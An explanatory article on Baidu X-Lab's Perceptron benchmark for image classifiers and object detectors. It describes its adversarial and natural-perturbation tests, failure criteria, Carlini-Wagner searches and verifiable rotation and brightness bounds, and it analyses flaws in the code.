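# Perceptron: Baidu X-Lab's robustness benchmark for image classifiers and object detectors

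## What Perceptron is and what it set out to add

Perceptron is an open-source software package that measures how easily an image-recognition system goes wrong. Baidu X-Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Baidu, published it in 2019. The package takes a neural network and a picture, searches for a changed version of the picture on which the network's answer fails, and reports how large the change had to be. It works on image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category, and on object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and label each one. For some kinds of change it also gives a range within which, according to X-Lab, the answer cannot fail. (An early neural network from the 1950s has the same name. It is a different thing.)

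The front page of the documentation, titled Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, gives an example run. The user starts a launcher script with five settings. The framework is Keras, a neural network library; the model is ResNet50, a widely used image classifier; and the image is example.png. The criterion, which defines a failure, is misclassification. The "metric", Perceptron's word for a test, is `carlini_wagner_l2`, an algorithm by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for a very small change to the image that makes the model label it differently. If the search succeeds, it produces an altered image, and the measurement is the distance between that image and the original.

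Perceptron Robustness Benchmark also includes a Python version of the same example. The script runs ResNet50 on the unaltered picture, treats the top-scoring class as the correct label, and passes the picture and label to the test. Nobody enters what the picture actually shows, so if ResNet50 mistakes a cat for a fox to begin with, the test measures how hard it is to change the model's answer from "fox". The result therefore measures how stable the model's prediction is, and a model could do well while being wrong.

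### Small changes and how to measure them

The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model's output becomes wrong by a stated rule. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes almost invisible to people can make a network's predictions wrong, as Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) recount in *Foolbox*. Pictures also change without an attacker when sensors add noise, cameras shake or tilt, or the light fades. X-Lab treats these natural perturbations as a matter of safety rather than security, and lists its noise tests under *Safety Metrics* in the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark.

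Whether a change to a picture is small depends on the distance, the formula that turns the difference between two pictures into a number. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one change shifts every value by 0.01 and another moves a single value from 0 to 1. Under mean squared error, the average of the squared differences, the first change comes to 0.0001 and the second to about 0.0000066, so the first is about fifteen times larger. Under L∞, the largest change to any one value, the first comes to 0.01 and the second to 1, so the second is larger. A score under one distance is therefore a very poor guide to the score under another. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Summary* lists both distances, along with mean absolute error and L0, a count of the values that differ. The base class for tests uses mean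 squared error by default.

The difficulty of the search depends on how much of the model the tester can see. A tester with a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes, and use it to decide which pixels to raise or lower. One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and changes every value by the same small step in the direction that increases the model's error. Foolbox, a package of attacks from the University of Tübingen, then searches for the smallest step that fools the model.

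Most cloud services don't provide gradients. They return a score for each category, or only a final answer, so the tester has to send in altered pictures and check the results. Rauber and colleagues sort attacks by what they need from the model into gradient-based, score-based and decision-based ones. They class added noise and blur as decision-based, since those tests need only the model's answer. Such tests suit Perceptron, which also connects to cloud services from Google and Baidu.

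With a distance and a criterion in hand, there is a standard definition of robustness, which Rauber and colleagues trace to Szegedy's paper:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta} \; d(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial}$$

$$R = \langle \rho(x) \rangle_x$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $\delta$ a change to it and $d$ the distance. The minimum perturbation $\rho(x)$ is the smallest change that makes the model fail on that picture, and $R$ is the average of $\rho(x)$ over many pictures. A higher $R$ means a more robust model.

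Nobody can compute $\rho(x)$ for a realistic network. Rauber and colleagues call finding the true minimum "close to impossible in any practical setting". People instead estimate it by running attacks, which are heuristics. A weak attack may find only a large change when a tiny one would have worked, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Rauber and colleagues therefore suggest running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds, which gives an upper bound on $\rho(x)$.

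Perceptron's makers also wanted to find a lower limit on the minimum perturbation. Perceptron Benchmark's *DNN Robustness Benchmark*, a page on the website of the security researcher Yunhan Jia, describes a plan to lower the upper limit with strong attacks and raise the lower limit with mathematical verification. The true value lies between the two limits.

The project's name calls it a "benchmark", which differs from a toolbox in that everyone uses the same attacks and settings, so different models' scores can be compared. A toolbox lets researchers attack a model with whatever methods they like. Rauber and colleagues list what anyone reporting Foolbox results should therefore state: the software version, the images, the attacks, any altered settings, the criterion and the distance. Changing any of these can change the average score even if the model stays the same.

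Foolbox's developers kept their toolbox separate from Bethge Lab's *Robust Vision Benchmark*, a package for preparing, testing and uploading submissions to a benchmark. A toolbox was also not always enough to build a benchmark on. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) found that the public toolboxes lacked some of the attacks they wanted to compare. Perceptron is both a toolbox and a benchmark, with a leaderboard in its documentation. The ResNet50 run above is an example of toolbox work, since it tests one model on one picture and produces one number.

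### Who made it

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the GitHub repository to 28 May 2019 and lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the code, including commercially. The copyright line in Baidu X-Lab's *perceptron.models* (2019), part of the documentation, names the lab but no individuals.

Perceptron's repository belongs to the GitHub account advboxes, named after AdvBox, the lab's toolbox for generating adversarial examples. AdvBox is the older project, with a repository dating from August 2018. Baidu's *AdvBox* (2018) already described it as a security toolbox widely used inside the company.

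The most direct account of how Perceptron and AdvBox relate is in *Advbox*, a paper by five X-Lab researchers (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020). They claim that AdvBox "can benchmark the robustness of machine learning models", but their section on evaluating robustness is entirely about Perceptron, which they call a sub-project that they "independently developed". The short section lists eight kinds of test, including bad weather, which isn't among the tests in Perceptron's own summary. It includes no scores for any model and no mention of verifiable bounds, the feature that most sets Perceptron apart. VentureBeat's article on the paper, *Baidu details its adversarial toolbox for testing robustness of AI models*, has only half a sentence on Perceptron and calls it a "sub-model" of AdvBox, although it is a benchmark and not a model.

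It is less clear who wrote the code. There is no known paper devoted to Perceptron, or announcement by Baidu of its release. Jia is an obvious candidate because InfoconDB's *Yunhan Jia* describes him as a senior security scientist at X-Lab, and the project page is on his site. But he is not an author of the AdvBox paper, which refers to Perceptron as its authors' own work.

The abstract of *Quantifying DNN Model Robustness to the Real-World Threats* (Zhong, Hu and Chen, 2020) describes a framework with much the same parts as Perceptron: a set of safety properties, tests that measure the minimal perturbation, and a choice of criteria. Zhong, Hu and Chen applied it to 13 image classifiers, three object detectors and three cloud services that moderate content. Zhenyu Zhong and Jia both appear on an X-Lab team slide in *Perception Deception*, a talk by Zhong, Jia and colleagues on attacking object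 detectors. It seems likely that the 2020 paper and Perceptron grew out of the same work, but this is an inference, since the abstract mentions neither Perceptron nor Baidu.

### The claimed improvements

X-Lab presents Perceptron as an advance on four existing toolboxes: CleverHans, Foolbox, AdvBox, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Foolbox's developers had set out to improve on CleverHans, a Python package of attacks by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. ART includes defences as well as ways to measure a model's weaknesses.

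X-Lab claims three advances over earlier toolboxes. Perceptron has a consistent programming interface, so users can easily evaluate models across frameworks, vision tasks and criteria. Its standardised tests make models comparable on a large collection of security and safety properties. It also gives verifiable bounds on robustness. A table in the documentation breaks these advances down into six properties, but it has no column for AdvBox, one of the toolboxes that X-Lab says Perceptron improves upon.

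| Property | Perceptron | CleverHans | Foolbox | IBM ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with at least TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same test code runs on every platform | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Criteria other than misclassification | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vision tasks other than classification | Yes | No | No | No |
| Standardised tests that make models comparable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
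| Verifiable robustness bounds | Yes | No | No | No |

X-Lab chose the six properties and judged which tools had them, so it is unsurprising that Perceptron has them all. By X-Lab's account, Foolbox lacks only two, support for tasks beyond classification and verifiable bounds. Foolbox already had a consistent interface and standardised tests, which make up most of Perceptron's headline claim. Perceptron's claimed advantage over CleverHans and ART is much larger, since X-Lab credits each with only one property, support for several frameworks.

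The Foolbox paper supports these marks. In 2017 the package already ran the same attacks on models from six frameworks and allowed custom criteria. It also had tests for Gaussian noise, uniform noise, salt-and-pepper noise (stray black and white dots), reduced contrast and blur, and each test searched for the smallest amount that caused a failure. Perceptron has all of these, along with tests for brightness, motion blur and rotation that have no counterpart in the 2017 paper.

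Some of Perceptron's own marks look generous. On the front page, X-Lab claims support for TensorFlow, but the summary of model wrappers, the pieces of code that give different models the same interface, lists Keras, PyTorch and several cloud services and has no entry for TensorFlow by itself. Keras models can run on top of TensorFlow, which may be what X-Lab had in mind. The mark for multiple tasks is fair because there are wrappers for object detectors, but the summary has none for face recognition, which X-Lab gives as an example of a task beyond classification.

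The table appears in the "stable" edition of the documentation. The "latest" edition of Perceptron Robustness Benchmark keeps the three claims but omits the table without explanation. The "latest" edition is probably newer, because it lists Baidu's own framework, PaddlePaddle, as supported, while the "stable" edition lists it as "in progress". The table may have been dropped because a list of what rival packages lack goes out of date whenever a rival adds a missing feature, but this is a guess.

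Perceptron borrows wording as well as features from Foolbox. Rauber and colleagues wrote that Foolbox improves on CleverHans "in three important aspects", and X-Lab used the same phrase for Perceptron's improvements on Foolbox and other tools. The overlap is closest in the criteria. Foolbox's documentation defines six, and Perceptron has all six under the same names. Five of the one-sentence definitions are identical, and the sixth differs only by a missing "the". Perceptron's *Criterial for Classification Models* also describes the underlying `Criterion` class in the same words as Foolbox, except that "should" is misspelled "shoud". The four distances have the same names too.

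Two teams would not write matching documentation independently, and Foolbox came first, so Perceptron's text must have come from Foolbox, perhaps by way of AdvBox. Baidu's *Advbox Family* calls AdvBox's attack component "inspired and based on FoolBox v1". Perceptron's front page has no such acknowledgement and mentions Foolbox only as something to improve upon. The notice at the top of Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.criteria.classification* (2019) names only Baidu as the copyright holder. Foolbox's MIT licence permits copying provided that substantial copies keep the original notice. It is unclear whether Perceptron's repository carries that notice elsewhere, and matching documentation does not by itself prove that the code is the same.

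Five of Perceptron's eleven criteria have no equivalent among Foolbox's six. These five cover object detectors and cloud services that screen pictures for pornography and other unsafe content.

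## How Perceptron searches for the smallest change that makes a model fail

For each run, a user combines a criterion with a model wrapper, a distance and a test. The user can swap one part and keep the rest, for example to run the same noise test on a Keras classifier and then on a Google service. Some combinations don't work, and a few that do work don't measure what a user would expect from their names.

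### The four parts

The model wrapper receives a picture as an array of numbers and returns the model's output, which is one score per category for a classifier, or labelled boxes with confidence scores for a detector. Models accept different ranges of pixel values. ResNet50 in the Keras example takes values from 0 to 255, while Perceptron's PyTorch models take values from 0 to 1. The user gives the wrapper the model's range once, and the tests keep their altered pictures within it.

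Some wrappers can also return a gradient, and Baidu X-Lab provides a separate class for them, `DifferentiableModel`. Perceptron's Keras wrapper belongs to this class. Its gradient has the same shape as the picture, with one slope for each pixel value.

The criterion receives the model's output and the original label, and returns true if the model has failed. The distance receives the original and the altered picture and returns a number. The test receives the original picture and its label, generates altered pictures, and returns the one closest to the original that made the model fail.

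Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.adversarial.base* (2019) defines a record that connects these parts. The record passes each altered picture to the wrapper, and the wrapper's output to the criterion. If the criterion reports a failure, the record computes the picture's distance from the original and stores the picture if it is closer than any earlier failure. Because every stored picture caused a failure, even a poorly designed test can't make a model look weaker than it is.

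The record checks the unaltered picture first. If the model already fails on it, the distance is zero, and the code in Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.base* (2019) prints a warning and skips the search. If the search finds no failure, the distance stays infinite. When distances are averaged over many pictures, the zeros lower the average, and a single infinite value makes it meaningless.

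### What counts as a failure for a classifier

Baidu defines eight criteria for classifiers, two of them for particular cloud services.

| Criterion | The model fails when |
|---|---|
| `Misclassification` | its top class is not the original label |
| `ConfidentMisclassification` | its top class is not the original label, and that class's probability reaches a chosen threshold |
| `TopKMisclassification` | the original label is not among its k highest-scoring classes |
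| `TargetClass` | its top class is one that the user chose in advance |
| `OriginalClassProbability` | the original label's probability is below a chosen threshold |
| `TargetClassProbability` | a chosen class's probability is above a chosen threshold |
| `MisclassificationAntiPorn` | Baidu's pornography filter finds "normal" more probable than "porn" |
| `MisclassificationSafeSearch` | Google SafeSearch rates a chosen kind of unsafe content at or below a chosen level |

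A model's minimum perturbation is at least as large under a stricter criterion. For example, any change that pushes the original label out of the top ten also pushes it out of first place, which already counts as plain misclassification. The probability criteria can also be met while the model's answer is still right. With a threshold of 0.5, the probability of "cat" could fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and still be the highest of any class. Baidu advises combining these criteria with one that checks the model's answer.

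Under the two cloud criteria, a filter fails if it passes an unsafe picture as safe, but not if it blocks a harmless one.

### Natural perturbations

The tests for noise, blur and other natural perturbations all use the same loop. Each test alters the picture slightly, sends it to the model and checks whether the output meets the criterion for failure. If it doesn't, the test makes the change stronger and tries again.

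Salt-and-pepper noise shows how this works. The strength $p$ is the probability that the test changes any given pixel. For each pixel $i$ of the picture $x$, the test draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} \text{black} & \text{if } u_i < p/2 \\ \text{white} & \text{if } u_i \ge 1 - p/2 \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default, the test divides the range from 0 to 1 into 10,000 levels, or one level per pixel if the picture has fewer than 10,000 pixels. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so the first level, 0.0001, changes about five of them. At the last level, every pixel is black or white.

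The test makes up to 10 sweeps by default, but the code in Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019) stops at the first failure unless the user turns early stopping off. With early stopping off, each failure narrows the next sweep. After a failure at level 0.05, for example, the test spreads its 10,000 levels over the range from 0 to 0.06. It also skips any picture farther from the original than the closest failure so far.

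Because the test stops at the first failure, its result depends partly on chance. It draws new noise at every level, and a different draw might have fooled the model earlier. The number of levels also affects the score. With 10,000 levels, the test tries 100 pictures at strengths up to 0.01, but with 100 levels it tries only one, so it has many more chances to find a small change that works with 10,000 levels. The example runs in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark use from 10 levels to the default 10,000.

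The other tests vary what they do to the picture:

- Gaussian and uniform noise add a random amount to every pixel value, over 10,000 levels.
- Blended noise mixes the picture with a picture of pure noise, also over 10,000 levels. The code in Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise* (2019) first draws up to 1,000 noise pictures to find one that meets the criterion by itself, because models tend to put most such pictures in the same class.
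- Gaussian blur and motion blur also have 10,000 levels by default. Motion blur smears the picture in a single direction, which the user can set.
- Contrast reduction, brightness and rotation have 1,000 levels each.
- The spatial test combines rotation with shifts of up to five pixels horizontally and vertically, according to Perceptron Robustness Benchmark.

Brightness and rotation also have a "verify" option, which produces the verifiable bound.

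The documentation describes the levels for additive noise as standard deviations, but Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019) multiplies by the level twice, once when it draws the noise and again when it adds it. Halving the level therefore cuts the noise to a quarter. This has little effect on the score, since Perceptron uses the altered picture itself, not the level, to calculate the distance.

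The brightness test has a more serious problem because its brightening steps are too large. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark divides the 1,000 levels equally between brightening and darkening, but brightening runs from 1 to 255 times the original brightness, so the first step is to about 1.5 times. A model that fails when a picture gets 10 percent brighter and one that fails only at 50 percent would both show their first failure at this step. The darkening steps are much finer, at about 0.2 percent of the original brightness each.

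Mean squared error, the default distance, is also an odd way to measure some of these changes. Rotating a detailed picture by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, so the error can be large even though a person would hardly notice, and the angle would be a more informative measure.

### The Carlini-Wagner test

Natural perturbations follow a fixed path from a little noise to a lot, while the Carlini-Wagner test can change the image in any direction and uses the gradient to choose which. Baidu (2019) based its version on Carlini's code.

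The test looks for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$D(x, x') + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\; Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x') + \kappa\Big)$$

The first term, $D$, is the distance from the original picture $x$. In the L2 version, it is the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. The second term penalizes pictures that don't fool the model. Here $Z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$, before it is converted into a probability, and $y$ is the original label. The margin $\kappa$ is zero by default.

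Suppose a model gives "cat" a score of 8 and the runner-up, "fox", a score of 5. The penalty is 3, and the test can reduce it by lowering the score for "cat" or raising the score for "fox". Once the scores are equal, the penalty is zero and only the distance from the original picture matters, so the test starts to undo its changes. If the score for "cat" becomes higher again, the penalty returns. The search tends to settle near the boundary between the two answers, close to the original picture. If the user has chosen a target class, the penalty is the gap between that class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

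Changing pixel values directly could push them outside the allowed range. The test avoids this by working with a new variable $w_i$ for each value, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 gives

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh w_i\right)$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so $x'_i$ stays between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is. The test can therefore use Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts its step size for each variable, without checking that $x'_i$ is within these limits.

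The constant $c$ sets the weight on fooling the model relative to staying close to the original picture. If $c$ is too small, the test barely changes the picture and never fools the model. If $c$ is too large, the test changes the picture more than necessary. Perceptron starts with $c = 0.01$ and multiplies it by 10 after each failed round until one succeeds. After that, each round tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. If 0.01 and 0.1 fail and 1 works, the fourth round uses 0.55. If that works too, the fifth uses 0.325.

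By default, the search runs for five rounds of up to 1,000 steps each. A round ends early if the total loss has barely fallen over the last 100 steps. Five rounds don't determine $c$ very precisely, and if none of them succeeds, the largest value tried is 100. More rounds would make the search more thorough but take more computing time.

The penalty does not adapt to every criterion. It reaches zero as soon as any other class catches up with the original label, even if the user wants the label out of the top ten. The test then stops lowering the label's rank, probably leaving it in second place. The Carlini-Wagner test suits `Misclassification` and `TargetClass`, but with `TopKMisclassification` it will usually find nothing unless the user sets a large margin. The general warning for failed searches mentions that the test may not support the criterion.

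### The L∞ version

Perceptron's second Carlini-Wagner test replaces the sum of squares with L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, but keeps the rest of the search the same. This makes optimisation difficult because only the most-changed value affects the distance, so only that value, or several if they tie, receives a gradient from it.

If the test has changed one value by 0.30 and another by 0.29, the distance term reduces only the first, and the penalty can push the second to 0.31. On the next step, the distance term reduces only the second. The search can go back and forth like this without reducing the largest change. This approach gave very poor results when the attack was being developed, so the original L∞ version instead penalises every change above a limit and lowers the limit by a tenth after each success. This restrains all the large changes at once.

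Perceptron's code also gets the sign of the distance gradient wrong for some pixel values. It takes the absolute difference between the two pictures and assigns a gradient of +1 wherever that difference is largest. This is correct if the test has raised the pixel value, but if the test has lowered it, the gradient should be −1. With the wrong sign, the distance term lowers the value even further. For models with pixel values from 0 to 255, the code also has a scaling error. It divides the distance by 255 but not the gradient, so the distance term is 255 times too strong.

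None of this produces false failures, since the criterion still checks every picture, but the test probably overstates how robust models are.

The reported number can also be misleading. According to Perceptron's *Security Metrics*, both Carlini-Wagner tests use mean squared error as the default distance. If a user runs the L∞ test without changing this setting, the search tries to minimise the L∞ distance, but Perceptron keeps the best picture by mean squared error.

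### Cloud services without gradients

The Carlini-Wagner test can't run on any of Perceptron's cloud models. It first checks whether the model's wrapper has functions for computing gradients. The cloud wrappers can only send a picture and return the service's answer, so the test logs an error and stops.

That leaves the natural perturbations, which need only the answer. Even these can be expensive, because every altered picture is a separate request to the service. Salt-and-pepper noise at its default settings could take 100,000 requests for one picture. The SafeSearch example uses just ten levels of contrast reduction, which is cheap but gives a very rough estimate. (The example's heading promises a spatial test, but its code reduces contrast.)

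SafeSearch also returns only a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or "unknown". By default, Perceptron counts a failure when the rating for adult content is "unlikely" or lower. "Unknown" has the lowest number on Perceptron's scale, so it also counts as a failure, even though SafeSearch hasn't rated the picture as safe.

Attackers don't always need gradients. Baidu's pornography filter, for example, returns probabilities, which a score-based attack could use to guide its search. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark summary lists no score-based attacks, so a cloud service could do well on every test Perceptron can run on it and still be easy for a determined attacker to fool.

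### Object detectors

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. It can miss an object, give it the wrong class, draw the box in the wrong place or report something that isn't there. Perceptron's simplest criterion for detectors, `TargetClassMiss`, is met when a chosen class disappears from the output. The documentation's example runs YOLOv3 on a picture of a car, and the test succeeds when no box in the output has the label "car". In a picture with three cars, the detector would have to miss or misclassify all three.

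Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.criteria.detection* (2019) also contains a regional variant that the summary doesn't list. The user picks a rectangle, and the model fails when no box of the chosen class overlaps that rectangle. Any overlap counts as a detection, so a box that only touches the rectangle's corner prevents a failure.

A third version is for Google's object detection service, but it appears to be broken. The record passes the output and the original label to every criterion, but this one accepts only the output, so Python should raise an error on the first picture. The other detector criteria expect a different output format, so they don't work with Google's service either.

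The Carlini-Wagner test for detectors raises an error if it isn't given a target class. It can make cars disappear, for example, but it can't search for mistakes without a target. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.adversarial.detection* (2019) shows that the model wrapper supplies the penalty and its gradient. The classifier version of the test turns off the penalty's gradient once the penalty reaches zero, but the detector version has no such step. Unless the wrapper's gradient falls to zero on its own, the detector test may keep changing the picture after the model has failed.

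The YOLOv3 example uses the L∞ version with a single round, so it keeps $c$ at 0.01 and doesn't search for a better value.

### WeightedAP

The most elaborate criterion, `WeightedAP`, compares all the boxes in the detector's output with a reference set and reports a failure if the difference exceeds a threshold. The code adds up penalties rather than computing average precision, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy that "AP" normally stands for.

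The code first matches boxes by position. An output box matches a reference box if their shared area is at least half of the total area that the two cover together. The class doesn't matter at this stage. With the default weights, the score is

$$S = \frac{L + F + M + 0.1\,E}{3.1}$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of matched boxes with the wrong class, and $E$ is the number of unmatched boxes, from either set, divided by the number of matched pairs plus unmatched boxes. $M$ is the average penalty for a missed object:

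$$M = \text{average of } \; 0.1 \cdot \frac{r}{r + 0.001} \cdot \frac{\text{area of the missed box}}{\text{total area of the reference boxes}}$$

The ratio $r$ is the total area of the reference boxes divided by the area of the picture. Unless the boxes are tiny, the fraction containing $r$ is close to 1. $F$ similarly penalizes output boxes that match nothing, relative to the total area of all output boxes.

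Suppose a picture shows two cars of equal size, each large enough for that fraction to be about 1. If the detector misses one car, $M$ is 0.05 because that car accounts for half the reference area, and $E$ is 0.5 because one of the two boxes has no match. The score is (0.05 + 0.05) / 3.1, or about 0.032. If the detector finds both cars but labels one a boat, $L$ is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, so the score is 0.5 / 3.1, or about 0.161.

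| What the detector does | $L$ | $M$ | $E$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one car | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.032 |
| Misses both cars | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.048 |
| Mislabels one car | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.161 |
| Mislabels both cars | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.323 |

By default, a wrong label counts five times as much as a missed object. Missing both cars scores less than a third as much as mislabelling one. This seems backwards for a self-driving car, since braking for a mislabelled object is usually better than not detecting it.

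`WeightedAP` has no default threshold, so the user has to choose one, and the weights make it easy to choose one that is too high. Missed objects alone produce a score of at most about 0.065, which happens when a picture has one object and the detector misses it. With a threshold of 0.1, a detector could miss every object in the picture without `WeightedAP` reporting a failure.

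## How Perceptron computes a verifiable bound and what the bound proves

The verifiable bound is meant to rule out failures within a range of brightness factors or angles. An ordinary Perceptron search can't do this, because the model may fail between two of the levels it tried. The brightness, rotation and spatial tests report the bound when the "verify" option is on.

The option works because digital pictures are discrete. An angle can take infinitely many values, but a picture has a limited number of pixels, each with a limited number of possible values, so rotating it by 10 degrees and by 10.00001 degrees may give exactly the same result. If a range of angles can produce only 50,000 different pictures, a tester can send all 50,000 to the model. If the model gets every one right, that proves it can't fail anywhere in that range. The proof uses only the model's answers, so it works for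 a cloud service as well as for a model that the tester can inspect.

### VeriVis, an earlier version of the idea

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a system called VeriVis that works this way. Perceptron's code for the three tests doesn't cite a paper, so no link to VeriVis is documented, but its rotation method closely matches the one in VeriVis.

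VeriVis looks for the "critical" values of a transformation's parameter, such as the angle of a rotation. No new image appears between two neighbouring critical values, so checking the critical values covers everything in between. For rotation, this requires an assumption about interpolation, the rule for filling in pixels when the rotated grid doesn't line up with the original. VeriVis assumes that each pixel moves as a whole to the nearest grid position, so the image stays the same until the nearest position changes for some pixel.

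The number of critical values depends on the size of the picture, regardless of the model's complexity. For rotations between −2 and 2 degrees, Pei and colleagues count at most 95,496 critical angles for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and 225,552 for one of 299 by 299. Checking a 224-by-224 picture with the image classifier VGG-19 took about 12 minutes on a laptop with a graphics card. Over ten pictures, these rotations changed VGG-19's answer at an average of about 25,300 angles per picture. Cloud services charged a tenth of a cent per query, so the same check would have cost about $95 per picture. The team left rotation out of its cloud tests.

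VeriVis could verify only about 31.7 percent of test images on average, according to the abstract. That figure matches the average of four results for a single network, MobileNet, on 100,000 images. The four results cover median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, with rates from 28.5 to 34.6 percent, and don't include rotation or brightness. MobileNet's accuracy on unaltered images was 70.7 percent.

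### Rotation

Perceptron's rotation code, published by Baidu (2019), first lists the critical angles. It puts the origin at the centre of the picture and spaces the pixel centres one unit apart, so the boundaries between grid cells run halfway between them. As the picture turns, the centre of a pixel at $(x, y)$ moves along a circle. Each point $(x', y')$ where the circle crosses a boundary gives a critical angle:

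$$\theta = \arccos \frac{x x' + y y'}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}\,\sqrt{x'^2 + y'^2}}$$

The VeriVis paper has almost the same formula, with what looks like a misprint in the numerator that Perceptron's code doesn't share.

The code does this for every pixel, adds the negative of each angle to cover turns in the other direction, and sorts the list. It then tests the angle halfway between each neighbouring pair, whereas VeriVis tests the critical angles themselves. Testing halfway avoids having to decide which way to round a pixel that sits exactly on a boundary. The code works outwards from zero in each direction until the model fails, and the last angle the model passed in each direction becomes the bound.

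A picture of 3 by 3 pixels is small enough to work through by hand. The middle pixel stays where it is. The pixel in the middle of the right-hand side starts at (1, 0). It reaches the boundary at $y = ½$ after a turn of 30 degrees and the boundary at $x = ½$ after 60 degrees. The top right corner starts at (1, 1), which is √2 units from the centre at 45 degrees. It crosses $x = ½$ at 69.3 degrees, after a turn of 24.3 degrees, and $x = -½$ after a turn of 65.7 degrees. By symmetry, the other sides and corners give the same angles. The next critical angle after 65.7 degrees is 114.3 degrees.

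| Range of angles | Angle tested | Each corner takes its value from | Each side pixel takes its value from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24.3° | none | itself | itself |
| 24.3 to 30° | 27.2° | the next side pixel | itself |
| 30 to 60° | 45° | the next side pixel | the next corner |
| 60 to 65.7° | 62.9° | the next side pixel | the next side pixel |
| 65.7 to 114.3° | 90° | the next corner | the next side pixel |

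Under VeriVis's assumption, rotating this picture by any angle from 0 to 90 degrees can produce only five arrangements of its pixels. One is the original, which Perceptron has already checked, so four tests cover the rest. Larger pictures need many more tests. A full turn of a 224-by-224 picture would take about 8.6 million at the density that Pei and colleagues report for that size.

### Brightness

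Perceptron changes the brightness by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor. (Pei and colleagues call this a change in contrast, and use "brightness" for adding a fixed amount.) Suppose that pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary 8-bit picture, and that the computer rounds each result down. A pixel with value $v$ then changes only when the factor $f$ brings $fv$ to a new whole number $m$, which happens at $f = m/v$. Two different thresholds that come from different pixel values $v$ and $v'$ must be at least this far apart:

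$$\left|\frac{m}{v} - \frac{m'}{v'}\right| = \frac{|m v' - m' v|}{v v'} \ge \frac{1}{255 \times 254}$$

The numerator of the middle fraction is a nonzero whole number, so it is at least 1. The denominator is at most 255 × 254. Thresholds from the same pixel value are even farther apart, by at least 1/255.

In verify mode, Baidu's brightness code changes the factor in steps of 1/255², or 1/65,025. The smallest gap between thresholds is slightly larger, at 1/64,770, so at least one tested factor falls between every neighbouring pair and the test can't skip a picture. This is probably why Baidu chose that step size, though it doesn't explain the choice. The argument depends on rounding down. If the computer rounded to the nearest whole number, thresholds could be half as far apart and the test could miss some pictures.

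Perceptron tests brightening factors from 1 to 255, which takes up to 16.5 million queries for one picture. Darkening adds about 65,000. Perceptron sends the pictures one at a time. Pei and colleagues measured about a tenth of a second per picture for VGG-19 run that way, and at that speed a complete brightening test would take about 20 days. Most tests should end much sooner, because a picture at many times its original brightness is almost entirely white and the model will probably fail. Perceptron still makes more queries than it needs to. VeriVis tests only the thresholds, and at most 65,536 of them cover every possible factor.

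### Gaps between the argument and the code

The rotation argument works only if each pixel moves as a whole, but the source code indicates that Perceptron rotates pictures differently. It calls `warpAffine`, from the image-processing library OpenCV, without specifying an interpolation method. The default, according to OpenCV's documentation, is bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels of the original. The blend changes gradually with the angle, so the picture keeps changing between critical angles.

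In the 3-by-3 example, all angles from 30 to 60 degrees should give the same picture. With bilinear interpolation, a side pixel keeps about 35 percent of its old value at 35 degrees but only 10 percent at 55 degrees. Perceptron tests 45 degrees and treats the result as valid for the whole range.

Small tilts are a particular problem because Perceptron tests nothing between zero and the first critical angle, which is about 0.26 degrees for a 224-by-224 picture. Under VeriVis's assumption, the picture wouldn't change in that range. With bilinear interpolation it does change, so the reported bound includes untested tilts of up to about 0.26 degrees in each direction.

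The code also calculates the critical angles around the true centre of the pixel grid but rotates the picture around a point half a pixel to the right and half a pixel down. Turning a 3-by-3 picture by 90 degrees around that point pushes one line of pixels out of the frame and leaves a black line on the opposite side. The critical angles change too. The middle pixel, which should stay still, crosses a boundary at 45 degrees, which isn't on Perceptron's list. Repairing the guarantee would therefore require matching the two centres as well as switching to nearest-neighbour interpolation.

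The code also gets the picture's size wrong for models that store the colour channels last, as Perceptron's Keras examples do. It takes the last two of the picture's three dimensions as the height and width. This is correct for a PyTorch picture of 3 by 224 by 224, but it treats a Keras picture of 224 by 224 by 3 as 224 pixels high and 3 wide. By a rough count, a picture of that size has about a fiftieth as many critical angles as the real one, so the test skips most of the angles it should try.

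The brightness test comes much closer to a proof. Its code multiplies the pixel values and keeps them within the allowed range but doesn't round them, so each factor produces a slightly different picture. No pixel changes by more than 1/255 of one 8-bit brightness level between neighbouring factors. A failure between them is unlikely, but the test doesn't rule it out. The test also doesn't prove anything about 8-bit pictures, because the model never receives the rounded versions. Rounding down before each query would fix this.

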